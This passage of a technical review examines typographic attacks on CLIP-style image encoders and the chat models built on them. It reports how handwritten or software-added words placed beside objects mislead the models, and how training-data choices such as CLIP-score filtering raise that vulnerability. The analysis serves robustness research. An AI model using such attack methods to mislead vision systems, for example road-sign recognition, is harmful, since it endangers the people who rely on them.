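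For unmodified models, however, *SCAM* (2025), a later collection of photographed attacks, reports that real and synthetic text lower accuracy by similar amounts. Synthetic attacks may therefore be good enough for estimating how vulnerable a model is, even if they are a poor way to choose between defences trained on synthetic text.

### Later encoders on the same photographs

The scores of 43%, 50% and 47% are now history. They belong to an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021, and many larger ones have followed. Liu and colleagues tested five encoders from OpenCLIP, all trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images with captions. Without any defence, they scored as follows:

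| Encoder | Ordinary pictures (ImageNet-100) | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8% | 56.4% | 46.2% | 59.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 79.9% | 54.6% | 46.2% | 60.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 83.8% | 53.4% | 39.4% | 50.9% |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.8% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 54.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 85.4% | 60.9% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Average | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |

The averages are two to eight points higher than the old ViT-B/32 scores. Some of this small improvement could come from better object recognition in general rather than from resistance to notes.

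Accuracy on ordinary pictures rises by more than ten points from the smallest encoder to the largest. Accuracy on RTA-100 falls over the first four encoders, then jumps to its highest value with the fifth. On the PAINT photographs, the largest encoder scores nine points below the smallest. This agrees with Ilharco and colleagues' finding about size, but a nine-point difference on this set is only ten photographs. Greater size evidently doesn't protect these models, but five encoders and so few pictures are too little evidence to tell whether it makes them more vulnerable.

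The unmodified ViT-B-32 in Joseph and colleagues' 2025 experiments is a small model, but it scored higher on each set than any of these five encoders. Its scores, between 54% and 66%, are also much higher than those Azuma and Matsui reported for a ViT-B/32. The two models share an architecture but may have had different training data, and the teams may have used different candidates or templates. A difference of a few points between two papers on one of these sets is therefore weak evidence that one model is safer than the other.

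### Household objects with notes on them

The three sets cover a narrow range of the writing found in real scenes. The words are English and appear on notes or tags attached to everyday objects or placed beside them, so we can learn little from these sets about shop signs, printed clothes or lettering on vehicles. Liu and colleagues made their edited ImageNet pictures, with neon signs and billboards, because they had a similar complaint about the existing sets. The five encoders averaged 57.7% on those pictures, close to their scores on RTA-100 and PAINT, but the attacks were again synthetic.

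Each set also came from a single research team, so its pictures all share that team's habits in framing, lighting and lettering. RTA-100 has the most varied tags, but every photograph in it was taken with the same model of phone.

The researchers also chose the attack words. Azuma and Matsui used the names of other objects in the set, which is fairer than OpenAI's search for words that worked especially well, but it means every tag exactly matches one of the model's candidate labels. An exact match probably helps the attack, judging by Noever and Noever's purse. Someone who sticks a note on an object without knowing the candidate labels would often write a word that isn't among them, and may well succeed less often than in these tests.

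## How often do photographed labels mislead today's contrastive models?

CLIP failed to name about half of the objects in the early photographs, but nobody had reported how often it would have failed on the same scenes without the writing. Researchers in Berlin built a larger collection that provides this comparison. They described it in a 2025 preprint, *SCAM* (Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models), which Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) have since published in a journal.

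### Three versions of each scene

Nine people took the pictures with nine different smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. For each picture, someone handwrote an English word or short phrase on a sticky note and put it next to an unrelated object. The collection has 1,162 photographs, with 660 object names and 206 attack words, compared with 100 of each in RTA-100.

Some of this variety comes from different names for the same kind of object, such as "trash bin", "trash can" and "trashcan", or "bike" and "bicycle". Still, 437 names occur only once, and the most frequent, such as "lamp" and "bottle", occur 13 times. There are 1,147 different combinations of object and word, so the photographs are much closer to independent than the 160 that Materzyńska and colleagues made from 20 objects.

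The attack words range from "lemon" and "zebra" to "pedestrian" and "no left turn", which could matter for self-driving cars. Each word appears in fewer than six pictures on average, too few to show which words work best.

The researchers then made two edited versions of every photograph. For NoSCAM, they covered the note with a patch of its own colour so that it looked blank. For SynthSCAM, they digitally put the same word back in the Roboto typeface and the colour of the original ink.

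Because the versions match, it is possible to measure what the writing itself does. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a model names the object in the NoSCAM version of picture $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a_i$ be the same for the handwritten version. Over $n$ pictures, the writing lowers accuracy by

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-a_i)$$

An unusual object, a bad angle or dim light affects both versions, so it can't by itself make $c_i$ differ from $a_i$. The note hides just as much of the scene when it is blank, so any difference comes from the writing on it.

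The two sets of pictures don't match perfectly, because the researchers edited the NoSCAM pictures but not the handwritten ones, which left the blank notes looking unnaturally flat. This can't have hurt the models much, since most of them got about 99% of the NoSCAM pictures right, and a flat yellow square is unlikely to help a model recognise a clock. The collection also has no notes with meaningless scribbles, which would have separated the effect of a readable word from that of pen marks in general. However, the test counts an answer as wrong only if the model ranks one particular word above the correct label, and a scribble would be unlikely to cause that.

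### Choosing between two names

Each model had to choose between the object's name and the attack word. For a clock with a note that says "taxi", the candidate labels are "clock" and "taxi". The researchers put each name into 32 prompt templates, including "a photo of a ..." and "graffiti of a ...", and averaged the resulting embeddings. If $x$ is the embedding of the picture and $y_{o,m}$ and $y_{w,m}$ are the embeddings of the object's name and the attack word in template $m$, the model is right when

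$$\cos(x,\bar{y}_o)>\cos(x,\bar{y}_w),\qquad \bar{y}_o=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{m=1}^{32}y_{o,m},\quad \bar{y}_w=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{m=1}^{32}y_{w,m}$$

Random guessing would score 50%. A model unaffected by the writing would score about as well as it does on NoSCAM, and one that relied only on the note's text would score close to zero.

This makes NoSCAM an easy test, because a clock looks nothing like a taxi. A model that is almost always right about the clean picture makes hardly any errors that could be confused with the effect of the writing. But the setup also favours the attacker, because the attacker's word is always one of the two possible answers.

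### Results for 99 models

In tests of 99 contrastive models from the OpenCLIP library, handwritten notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some contrasting cases. LAION-2B is a public collection of captioned web images, and WebLI is Google's own collection.

| Model | Training data | Blank note (NoSCAM) | Handwritten word (SCAM) | Word added by software (SynthSCAM) |
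|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI | 98.19 | 32.90 | 26.36 |
| ViT-L-14-336 | OpenAI | 99.22 | 33.85 | 26.44 |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 99.14 | 40.14 | 26.61 |
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 96.47 | 60.81 | 33.59 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | LAION-2B | 99.40 | 70.89 | 58.91 |
| ViT-B-32 | LAION-2B | 98.45 | 74.68 | 56.16 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | WebLI | 99.22 | 81.40 | 75.45 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16, multilingual | WebLI | 99.40 | 89.66 | 85.70 |

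OpenAI's ViT-L-14 correctly named the object in 1,151 of 1,161 clean pictures, but in only 466 of the versions with handwriting. The total of 1,161 is inferred from the published percentages, which suggest that the researchers left one picture out. The handwriting must therefore have turned between 685 and 695 right answers into wrong ones, or about 60% of the pictures.

A score of 40% also means that the model matched the picture to the note more often than to the object. With this many pictures, the sampling error is about three points either way, so the result is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Eight of the 99 models scored below 50% on the handwritten notes, and OpenAI trained all eight. They include RN50x4, which Goh and colleagues examined in 2021. ViT-B-32 is the only OpenAI model that scored above 50%, and every model from other organisations scored at least 57%.

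So the model fooled by the "iPod" note on the apple belongs to an unusually susceptible family. A typical model in this test does better, with a median accuracy of 72% on the handwritten notes, but it still gives the attack word for more than a quarter of the pictures.

The average fall of 26 points depends on which models are in the library, and some are near-duplicates, such as two snapshots from the same training run. Twelve others are weak models trained on at most 128 million image-caption pairs. They got only 73% to 90% of the clean pictures right, and the handwriting made almost no difference to them, presumably because they never learned to read. Leaving them out raises the average fall to about 30 points.

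### Two candidates compared with a full list

Scoring with only two candidates might exaggerate the note's influence, since every wrong answer has to be the attack word. This can be checked for RTA-100, because Liu and colleagues scored five LAION-2B encoders on the full list of names and counted how often the answer was the word on the tag. In the table, the two-candidate scores come from *SCAM*, and the last column shows how much of the effect remains with the full list.

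| Encoder | Two candidates: object | Full list: object | Full list: attack word | Full list: another name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 64.2% | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 56.4% | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | 55.6% | 53.4% | 42.0% | 4.6% |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.1% | 50.3% | 45.8% | 3.9% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 58.5% | 61.0% | 32.5% | 6.5% |

Even when the models could choose from the full list of names, 70% to 92% of their errors were the attack word. Near-synonyms and lookalikes account for few of the errors, with the smallest share in the middle-sized encoders. The models therefore choose the attack word almost as often from the full list as when the only other option is the object's name, at least when the list includes the attack word.

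The last two rows look wrong, since a longer list can't raise a model's accuracy on the same pictures. The two teams must have used different templates or prepared the pictures differently, and for ViT-bigG/14 these differences changed accuracy by at least 2.5 points. *SCAM* also includes two versions of ViT-g/14, and the table gives the one that was trained longer.

### Architecture, patches and resolution

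The researchers report that vision transformers resist the notes better than ResNets. Among OpenAI's models, the four transformers averaged 43.6% on the handwritten notes and the five ResNets 35.8%. But most of this difference comes from ViT-B-32. The other three transformers averaged 37.9%, only two points above the ResNets.

Their comparison of SigLIP with CLIP uses even fewer models: two pairs trained on LAION-COCO NLLB, a smaller collection with translated captions. The SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and the CLIP models 69.0%. SigLIP leads by only one point in the base-sized pair but by more than 12 in the large pair. The comparison might not isolate the architecture either, because people who train a model on a small budget often start from an image encoder that someone else trained on other data.

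There is better evidence that SigLIP models in general do well. All 11 that Google trained on WebLI scored between 81% and 90% on the handwritten notes. These scores don't show whether the loss function or the training data is responsible, but the data can make a large difference. ViT-B-16 models with the CLIP architecture scored from 40% to 92% depending on their training data.

Patch size is the other feature the researchers single out. They compared six LAION-2B models and concluded that smaller patches generally make a model more susceptible. ViT-B-32, with the largest patches, had the highest accuracy. But the six models also differ in size, and ViT-bigG-14 did better than ViT-B-16 despite its slightly smaller patches. It is cleaner to compare ViT-B-32 with ViT-B-16 on the same training data, because these two have the same number of layers. The researchers' full results allow six such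 comparisons:

| Training data | 32-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60.8% | 39.7% |
| MetaCLIP, full version | 79.9% | 60.8% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0% | 58.7% |
| DataComp-XL | 79.3% | 68.4% |
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | 63.5% | 68.9% |

In five of the six cases, the model with smaller patches was more susceptible, by 5 to 21 points. LAION-400M is the exception. Smaller patches may increase susceptibility by making letters easier to read, since a word on a note spans more patches.

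If that were the full explanation, a higher input resolution should have the same effect, because it also spreads the word over more patches. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 did worse when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, falling from 40% to 34%. So did two of three models from CLIPA, a cheaper way of training CLIP. But SigLIP's ViT-B-16 improved from 81% at 224 pixels to 86% at 512, even though the larger input gives it 1,024 patches instead of 196. Perhaps extra detail helps a model both recognise the object and read the note, and the stronger effect differs between models.

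Model size made little difference. Among the LAION-2B models, accuracy on the handwritten notes is 69% for ViT-B-16, between 62% and 63% for the main versions of the next three sizes, and 71% for ViT-bigG-14. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on RTA-100, where accuracy declined over the smaller encoders but was highest for the largest. Hufe and colleagues trained probes that showed encoders of every size can read the word. This may be one reason size doesn't matter more, since the models would then differ mostly in how much the word affects their predictions.

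The size of the note matters more. Averaged over all 99 models, accuracy fell steadily as the note took up more of the picture. Difficult objects can't explain much of this, because the models recognised nearly all the objects next to blank notes. But the photographers didn't vary the note's size independently. A note fills more of the frame when the object next to it is small, and a small object might have less influence on the embedding even if the model can still name it. To isolate the effect of the lettering's size, someone would have to photograph the same object with notes of different sizes.

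### Is text added by software a good substitute?

On average, words added by software lowered accuracy by 36 points, ten more than handwritten words did. The researchers still conclude that synthetic attacks are just as effective as real ones and a reliable proxy for them, which would mean that nobody needs to write and photograph notes for future tests.

Their picture-by-picture comparison is more informative. For the models with over 90% accuracy on NoSCAM, they counted how often each version of the word fooled the model and averaged the counts:

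| | Software-added word fails | Software-added word succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten word fails | 648 | 154 |
| Handwritten word succeeds | 18 | 341 |

The attack succeeded on 359 of 1,161 pictures (31%) with a handwritten word and on 495 (43%) with a word added by software. The two versions had the same outcome on 85% of the pictures. They would agree on about 53% if their outcomes were unrelated, so chance could account for much of the agreement, but not all of it.

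When the two labels gave different results, the software-added word had almost always succeeded and the handwritten word had failed. The handwritten word failed on 154 of the 495 pictures where the software-added word succeeded (nearly a third), and succeeded on only 18 of the 666 where the software-added word failed (less than 3%). A synthetic test is therefore good at finding pictures on which a model is safe from this kind of note, but it overstates the danger on the rest.

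This would be easy to correct for if the exaggeration were the same for every model, but it isn't. OpenAI's ViT-B-32 scored 27 points lower on the software-added words than on the handwritten ones. For one of the largest SigLIP models, the difference was less than a point. The choice of test can even change which of two models looks safer:

| Model | Handwritten word | Software-added word |
|---|---|---|
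| ViT-B-32, MetaCLIP (full version) | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| Large SigLIP model, LAION-COCO NLLB | 73.9% | 75.4% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that Roboto is easier to read than handwriting. Apart from the twelve weak models, which neither kind of word affects much, most models with the smallest gaps have high-resolution inputs or large encoders, which may help them read untidy letters. Among the LAION-2B models, the gap shrinks from 18.5 points for ViT-B-32 to 12 for ViT-bigG-14. A model that reads poorly might be unaffected by a handwritten note but still misled by a printed label, in which case the synthetic score would be the better guide to the effect of packaging or shop signs. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't photograph any printed labels.

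SynthSCAM resembles real labels more closely than most synthetic attacks do, including those of OpenAI and of Azuma and Matsui. Its word is on the same note, in the same place and in the same colour of ink as the real one. The 85% agreement is therefore little evidence of how well the other methods stand in for a real label.

### Chat models with a CLIP encoder

Many chat models that take images reuse a contrastive encoder. The LLaVA models in *SCAM* all use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, which by itself scored only 34% on the handwritten notes. When the researchers asked each chat model to pick the object or the attack word, LLaVA 1.6 scored 58% with a language model of 7 billion parameters, 58% with 13 billion and 85% with 34 billion. All three versions scored above 97% on the blank notes. Since they share an encoder, most of the improvement presumably comes from the larger language model. It isn't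 due to worse reading, because the 34-billion version also did best on tests of reading text in images. Telling the chat models not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference. A sturdier encoder didn't help either when the researchers retrained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 with one from CLIPA that scores 75% by itself. The retrained model scored 45% on the handwritten notes, compared with 55% for the original, but it was also worse on the blank ones (90% against 97%), and the researchers tried only this one replacement, without tuning the training for it. Chat models therefore inherit the weakness from the encoder, but an encoder's own score is a poor predictor of the chat model's score.

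### Newer encoders

The 99 models do not include the newest encoders. Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2, which Meta released in 2025, don't seem to have published scores on photographed labels. Nine first-generation MetaCLIP models scored between 58% and 80% on SCAM, but those scores are weak evidence of how their successors would do. Older encoders are also still used in other systems, including LLaVA and the image generator Kandinsky. Kandinsky uses the LAION-2B version of ViT-bigG-14, which picks the word on the note over the object's name in 29% of the SCAM pictures.

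There is one independent test of SigLIP 2, Google's successor to SigLIP. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models, including four versions of SigLIP 2, on RTA-100, on ImageNet pictures with misleading class names added by software, and on several other kinds of difficult picture. SigLIP 2 was the most accurate in nearly all of these tests.

Most surprisingly, "robust" CLIP models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, did worse than ordinary CLIP on RTA-100, with an accuracy of 31.6%. It seems that someone who chose such a model for its safety would have got one that a handwritten tag fools more easily. There was little reason to expect this training to help, because a word on a tag is not a tiny change, but it is less clear why it would do harm.

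RTA-100 has no matching pictures without the writing, which makes both results harder to interpret. The robust models also scored only 34.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, so they may have missed some of the tagged objects because they are worse at recognising objects in unfamiliar photographs. SigLIP 2 could also owe part of its lead to better object recognition. Running it on SCAM and NoSCAM would show how much of the lead comes from that.

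However, the first SigLIP models did well in the matched comparison, so SigLIP 2 may really be harder to mislead. Jia and colleagues suggest that more diverse or more carefully chosen training data could be the reason, but they did not test this.

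## What in the training data makes these models follow written words?

Pictures on the web often contain words that also appear in their captions, so a model that can read those words matches pictures to captions more easily. How often reading helps depends partly on how the training set's makers selected the image-caption pairs. In *SCAM*, models with the same architecture differed widely in how well they resisted handwritten notes, depending on their training data. How well a model learns to read also depends on how long it trains.

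### Why reading lowers the loss

Suppose a batch contains four photographs from an online shop. Each shows the same white tube of shower gel, and the captions are "vanilla shower gel", "mint shower gel", "coconut shower gel" and "lavender shower gel". The tubes differ only in the name printed on them. With invented cosines and a scale of 100, the contrastive loss for one photograph would be:

| Model | Cosine, own caption | Cosine, each other caption | Probability of own caption | Loss |
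|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't read | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Can read the name | 0.29 | 0.24 | 98% | 0.02 |

The first model gives all four photographs the same embedding, so it can only guess which caption fits each one, and its loss is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The second model's loss is close to zero. Both losses are the same when the model has to pick the photograph that fits a caption.

The second model only has to represent the letters on the tube and the spelling in the caption in a similar way, even if it has learned nothing about vanilla. Materzyńska and colleagues showed that CLIP can do this even for nonsense strings.

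In a real batch of 32,768 pairs, the picture alone is enough to rule out captions about dogs or cars, so much of the remaining loss comes from pairs with similar pictures. If one pair in a thousand shows a tube like this, a batch contains about 33 of them. A model that recognises the tube but can't read the name would still have a loss of $\log 33$, or about 3.5.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

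In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition program on almost two billion images from LAION-2B to find out how common such pairs are. The program found text in 54.6% of the images. For 33.4% of all the images, the caption repeated at least one word from the picture. They call such captions "parrot captions".

They also measured how much of each caption the picture contains. If $C$ is the set of different words in the caption and $O$ the set of words that the program read in the image, the overlap is

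$$r=\frac{|C\cap O|}{|C|}$$

The average overlap between caption words and words in the images was 15.4% over the whole collection and 28.2% for images with text. Counting near matches, which allows for the program's reading errors, raised these figures to 30.5% and 55.8%. The paper's headline claim that about 30% of caption words are in the pictures uses the near-match figure for the whole collection. Some of the matches must be trivial, since the method counts "the" like any other word.

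Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in *T-MARS* when they sorted a much smaller sample by hand. In 500 random image-caption pairs from LAION, about 40% of the images contained text related to the caption. In half of those, the text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption, as on many book covers. Another 10% of the images had unrelated text, such as the name of a website.

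When an image in this sample contained text, the text fitted the caption about four times out of five. Relying on written words therefore helps a model trained on such pairs match images to captions, and nothing in its training marks a handwritten note on an apple as an exception.

### Training with and without the words

These counts show that reading would help, but testing whether models learn to read for that reason requires changing the data and training new models. Lin and colleagues did this with small subsets of LAION-2B. A ViT-B trained on 12 million random pairs classified 31.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Training on 12 million pairs whose images contained no text raised accuracy to 37.0%, while training only on images with text lowered it to 12.9%.

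Text in the training images did little harm by itself. In another experiment, a ViT-B was trained on three million images that all contained text, with captions that repeated none of the words. It scored 13.2%, about the same as a ViT-B trained on three million random pairs (13.1%). Accuracy fell to 2.9% when the images contained at least 30% of the caption's words, and to 1.3% when they contained every word.

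The models trained only on images with text were also the best at matching a picture of a word with the word itself. However, Lin and colleagues didn't test these models on misleading labels.

In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple (2023) started with 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, of which about 40% had text in the image. They trained four ViT-B/16 models: one on all the pairs, one on a random 0.7 billion, one on the 0.7 billion whose images had no detectable text, and one on the full set with the text blurred. Each model saw about 11 billion samples, counting repeats. To test them, the researchers wrote a wrong class name on every ImageNet validation picture, choosing the class that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was most likely to confuse with the right one.

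| Training data | Clean ImageNet | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.66% | 35.73% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.18% | 35.72% |
| 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.34% | 45.78% |
| 0.7 billion without text | 70.77% | 68.78% |

This is the best evidence that the training data causes the weakness. The wrong word lowered the first model's accuracy by 33 percentage points and the last one's by only two. The random subset rules out dataset size as an explanation, and all four models trained for the same number of steps. A larger ViT-L/14 gave almost the same result, with 74.55% accuracy under attack after training without text and 41.50% after training on everything.

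Surprisingly, blurring helped much less than removing the images. Cao and colleagues don't explore why, but their text detector probably missed some words. If it missed two of the ten words on a poster, those two would still be readable in the blurred set, whereas the filter would have removed the whole poster.

### Removing only the pairs that depend on text

Discarding every image with text also discards many useful pictures of objects. Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring) to keep those. It works in four steps:

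1. A program detects where the text is in each image, without reading it.
2. It paints over those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. An existing CLIP model computes the cosine similarity between the painted-over image and the original caption.
4. The half of the pairs with the lowest scores drops out. The new model trains on the rest, using the original images with their text intact.

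A book cover that fits its caption only through the title gets a low score in step 3, while a labelled wine bottle can still score well because it looks like a wine bottle. For comparison, an older filter, text matching, drops an image whenever its text shares five consecutive characters with the caption. The two filters kept these shares of the 500 hand-sorted pairs:

| What in the image fits the caption | Pairs | Kept by T-MARS | Kept by text matching |
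|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only, no text | 234 | 67% | 99% |
| Picture only, unrelated text | 49 | 71% | 89% |
| Picture and text | 96 | 48% | 22% |
| Text only | 103 | 7% | 8% |
| Nothing | 18 | 29% | 100% |

T-MARS removes nearly all the text-only pairs, as intended, but it also removes a third of the ordinary pictures and half of those in which both the picture and the text fit the caption. It still improved accuracy. On a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, a ResNet-50 scored 26.3% on ImageNet without further filtering, 29.1% with text matching and 32.5% with T-MARS.

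Maini and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and didn't test whether their models resist misleading labels. T-MARS may give less protection against such labels than Apple's filter, because it keeps the images of labelled wine bottles, and reading those labels still helps a model match the images to their captions.

### How a CLIP filter selects for writing

Many training sets have already passed through a filter that does nearly the opposite. Raw pairs from the web are noisy, so dataset builders want to drop those whose captions don't fit the pictures. They usually compute each pair's CLIP score with one of OpenAI's models and discard the pairs that score low, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes. LAION's builders set the cut-off at about 0.28. They had 50 billion pairs before this step and 5.85 billion in the finished LAION-5B, of which LAION-2B is the English part.

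*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), a paper on data filtering, points out that an image-caption pair can get a very high CLIP score just because the image contains words from the caption. It suggests scoring a mirror image instead, which makes the writing hard to read but leaves most objects recognisable.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect by painting over words in LAION-2B images and computing the CLIP score again:

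| Image | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No text in the image | 0.322 |
| Text in the image | 0.336 |
| Words shared with the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Similar areas elsewhere painted over | 0.334 |

Painting over the shared words lowered the score by 0.037, while painting over similar areas elsewhere lowered it by 0.002, so the words themselves must account for most of the drop. The average score without them is still above the filter's cut-off of 0.28, so a typical pair would have passed anyway. The words matter for pairs close to the cut-off, but the pairs that failed can't be counted because they aren't in LAION-2B.

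A filter can change a dataset even if it only moderately favors pairs with matching text. If these pairs pass at rate $p_t$ and other pairs at rate $p_o$, the filter multiplies the odds of matching text by $p_t/p_o$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of raw pairs have matching text, and that the filter passes 20% of them and 10% of the rest. The share of pairs with matching text then rises from 15% to 26%.

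Conceptual 12M, a smaller dataset filtered with fixed rules and no CLIP model, gives a rough idea of web data without CLIP filtering. Lin and colleagues found text in 37% of its images. In those images, the exact overlap between the text and the caption was 15.9%, compared with 28.2% in LAION-2B. The rules may have removed text for other reasons, so CLIP filtering may not explain the whole difference.

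A high CLIP score can even indicate poor training data. Lin and colleagues grouped pairs by how much the score dropped when they painted over all the text, then trained a ViT-B on three million pairs from each group:

| Drop in CLIP score without the text | Average CLIP score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the score rose) | 0.319 | 12.3% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 7.9% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 3.1% |
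| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.6% |

Filtering by CLIP score still helps with raw web data. Maini and colleagues report that it raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3% on a pool of 128 million unfiltered pairs, presumably because it removes many captions unrelated to their pictures. On the LAION pool, which had already passed such a filter, a second, stricter filter lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy slightly, from 26.3% to 25.7%.

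*LAION-5B* (2022) warned that its CLIP-based filter might exacerbate biases that CLIP already had. But the filter can't explain why the first CLIP could read, because OpenAI had no earlier CLIP to filter with. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched the web for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Many of those images probably contained words from their captions too, but OpenAI hasn't released the data, so outsiders can't check.

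A filter can pass on some of an older model's weakness without making the new model easier to mislead than the old one. In *SCAM*, which compares models by their answers, OpenAI's models did worse than those trained on LAION-2B. Lin and colleagues believe that models trained on LAION are more biased towards text, because the average cosine similarity between a picture of a word and the word itself is 0.368 for a LAION-2B model and 0.317 for OpenAI's. However, cosines from different models aren't directly comparable, since each model has its own typical range.

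### One architecture, several training sets

The clearest test of the filter comes from DataComp, a competition in building training sets. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, collected a pool of 12.8 billion pairs called CommonPool without filtering it by CLIP score. They then trained models on different selections from it, using the same code and the same amount of training for each selection. At the competition's "large" scale, each model is a ViT-B-16 that sees 1.28 billion samples. *SCAM* tested seven of these models on blank notes and handwritten words:

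| Selection from the pool | Blank note | Handwritten word | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions that mention ImageNet classes | 98.36% | 91.82% | 6.5 |
| Images that resemble ImageNet classes | 98.45% | 90.96% | 7.5 |
| Basic quality rules | 98.62% | 90.09% | 8.5 |
| No selection | 98.02% | 88.72% | 9.3 |
| DataComp's own choice (image filter and CLIP score) | 98.19% | 80.10% | 18.1 |
| LAION's rules, including a CLIP score | 97.59% | 79.24% | 18.4 |
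| CLIP score only | 98.54% | 71.15% | 27.4 |

The three selections that used a CLIP score ranked lowest. Selecting by CLIP score alone scored 17.6 points lower than no selection, and *SCAM* concludes that the filter appears to pass on the susceptibility of the model that computed the scores.

The dataset in the first row, which *SCAM* calls text-filtered, was filtered only by its captions, so its images can still contain writing. Its score of 91.82% is therefore not evidence for removing writing from images, and its three-point lead over the unfiltered pool is small.

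Models trained on captions and images selected for their resemblance to ImageNet resisted the notes slightly better, even though that data is also cleaner than the raw pool. This is evidence against the objection that a model learns faster from cleaner data and so may have learned to read better by the end of its training.

The choice of scoring model may also matter. The builders used OpenAI's ViT-L-14 for the selection in the last row. Handwritten notes mislead that model far more often than they mislead the ViT-B/32 in LAION's original filter. That difference would fit the smaller fall with LAION's rules, although the two selections also differ in other ways.

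### Longer training also teaches reading

A ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B scores 69.16% on the handwritten words. This figure is not directly comparable with the 91.82% in the table, because the LAION model saw about 34 billion samples during training, nearly 27 times as many as the other model.

More training alone seems to lower resistance. The model trained on DataComp's own selection of data scored 80.10% at the large scale but 68.39% at the extra-large scale, where the same architecture was trained on about ten times as many samples from a pool ten times the size. Two versions of ViT-g-14 were trained on the same dataset, LAION-2B, for different lengths of time. The version trained on about 12 billion samples scored 69.25%, and the one trained on 34 billion scored 61.93%, though its larger batches may have contributed to the drop.

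Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, studied when models learn to read during training. They trained ViT-B/16 models on DataComp-1B, a set of 1.4 billion image-text pairs partly selected by CLIP score, and tested them at 32 points along the way. Given a picture of a written caption, the model had to find the same caption among 3,000 texts. This ability appeared abruptly after about 200 million samples, whether the full run was 256 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion samples long, while object recognition improved gradually from the start.

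They suggest that models in contrastive training tend to learn the general content of a picture first and finer symbols later. This would make sense for the shower gel, since a printed name is most useful once the model can tell the tube from everything else in the batch. At the end of training, the models found the right text for more than 70% of the written captions, but matched a written caption to a photograph of the scene it described in only about 10% of cases. Even the models that could read well only weakly connected words with the appearance of the things they described.

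The same threshold explains why the filter has no visible effect on the smallest DataComp models. At 128 million samples, a ViT-B-32 trained on the pairs with high CLIP scores named the object in 91.30% of the pictures with blank notes and 90.70% of those with handwriting. Like the other weak models in *SCAM*, it probably couldn't read, so the filter had no reading ability to strengthen.

The accuracy gains from T-MARS may come from removing pairs that the models couldn't use, rather than from preventing them from learning to read. In a separate experiment, Maini and colleagues found that adding text-only images harmed accuracy about as much as adding mismatched pairs. They trained those models on only about 600,000 samples. To a model that can't read, a book cover and its title are a mismatched pair.

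The choice of data still matters with longer training. At DataComp's extra-large scale, with 12.8 billion samples and a ViT-L-14, the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 74.68% on the handwritten words in *SCAM*, while the one trained on pairs selected by CLIP score scored 57.62%. This 17-point gap is almost the same as at the large scale. Filtering by LAION's rules made almost no difference at this scale (74.94%). Apple's ViT-B/16 lost only two points to misleading words after training on 11 billion samples without text in the images. Long training seems to make models follow written words only if the training images contain words.

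### What a model loses without the words

Lin and colleagues measured the cost of removing text from the training images with BLIP, an image-text model that can also answer questions and write captions. They trained it on three sets of three million pairs, then fine-tuned and tested it on two tasks that require reading and two that mostly don't:

| Training images | Questions about text (TextVQA) | Search for images with text (TextCaps) | Ordinary questions (VQAv2) | Ordinary search (COCO) |
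|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.4% | 56.3% | 71.1% | 48.9% |
| All with text | 19.1% | 70.1% | 68.9% | 42.9% |
| None with text | 13.7% | 31.8% | 71.2% | 50.0% |

The search columns show the share of captions for which the model ranked the right image first. Compared with training on random data, removing the images with text raised this share by about one point in ordinary search but lowered it by more than 24 points in search for images with text. That makes removing them a poor choice for a system that has to find products by name, though it might suit one that only sorts photographs of animals.

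Cao and colleagues accept that their model may lose the ability to read and overlook useful text, such as a book's title. They propose using a separate text-recognition program to read it. Their filter also improves ordinary accuracy less in larger models. On clean ImageNet pictures, it raised accuracy by 2.1 points for ViT-B/16 but only 0.3 points for ViT-L/14.

### Newer ways of choosing the data

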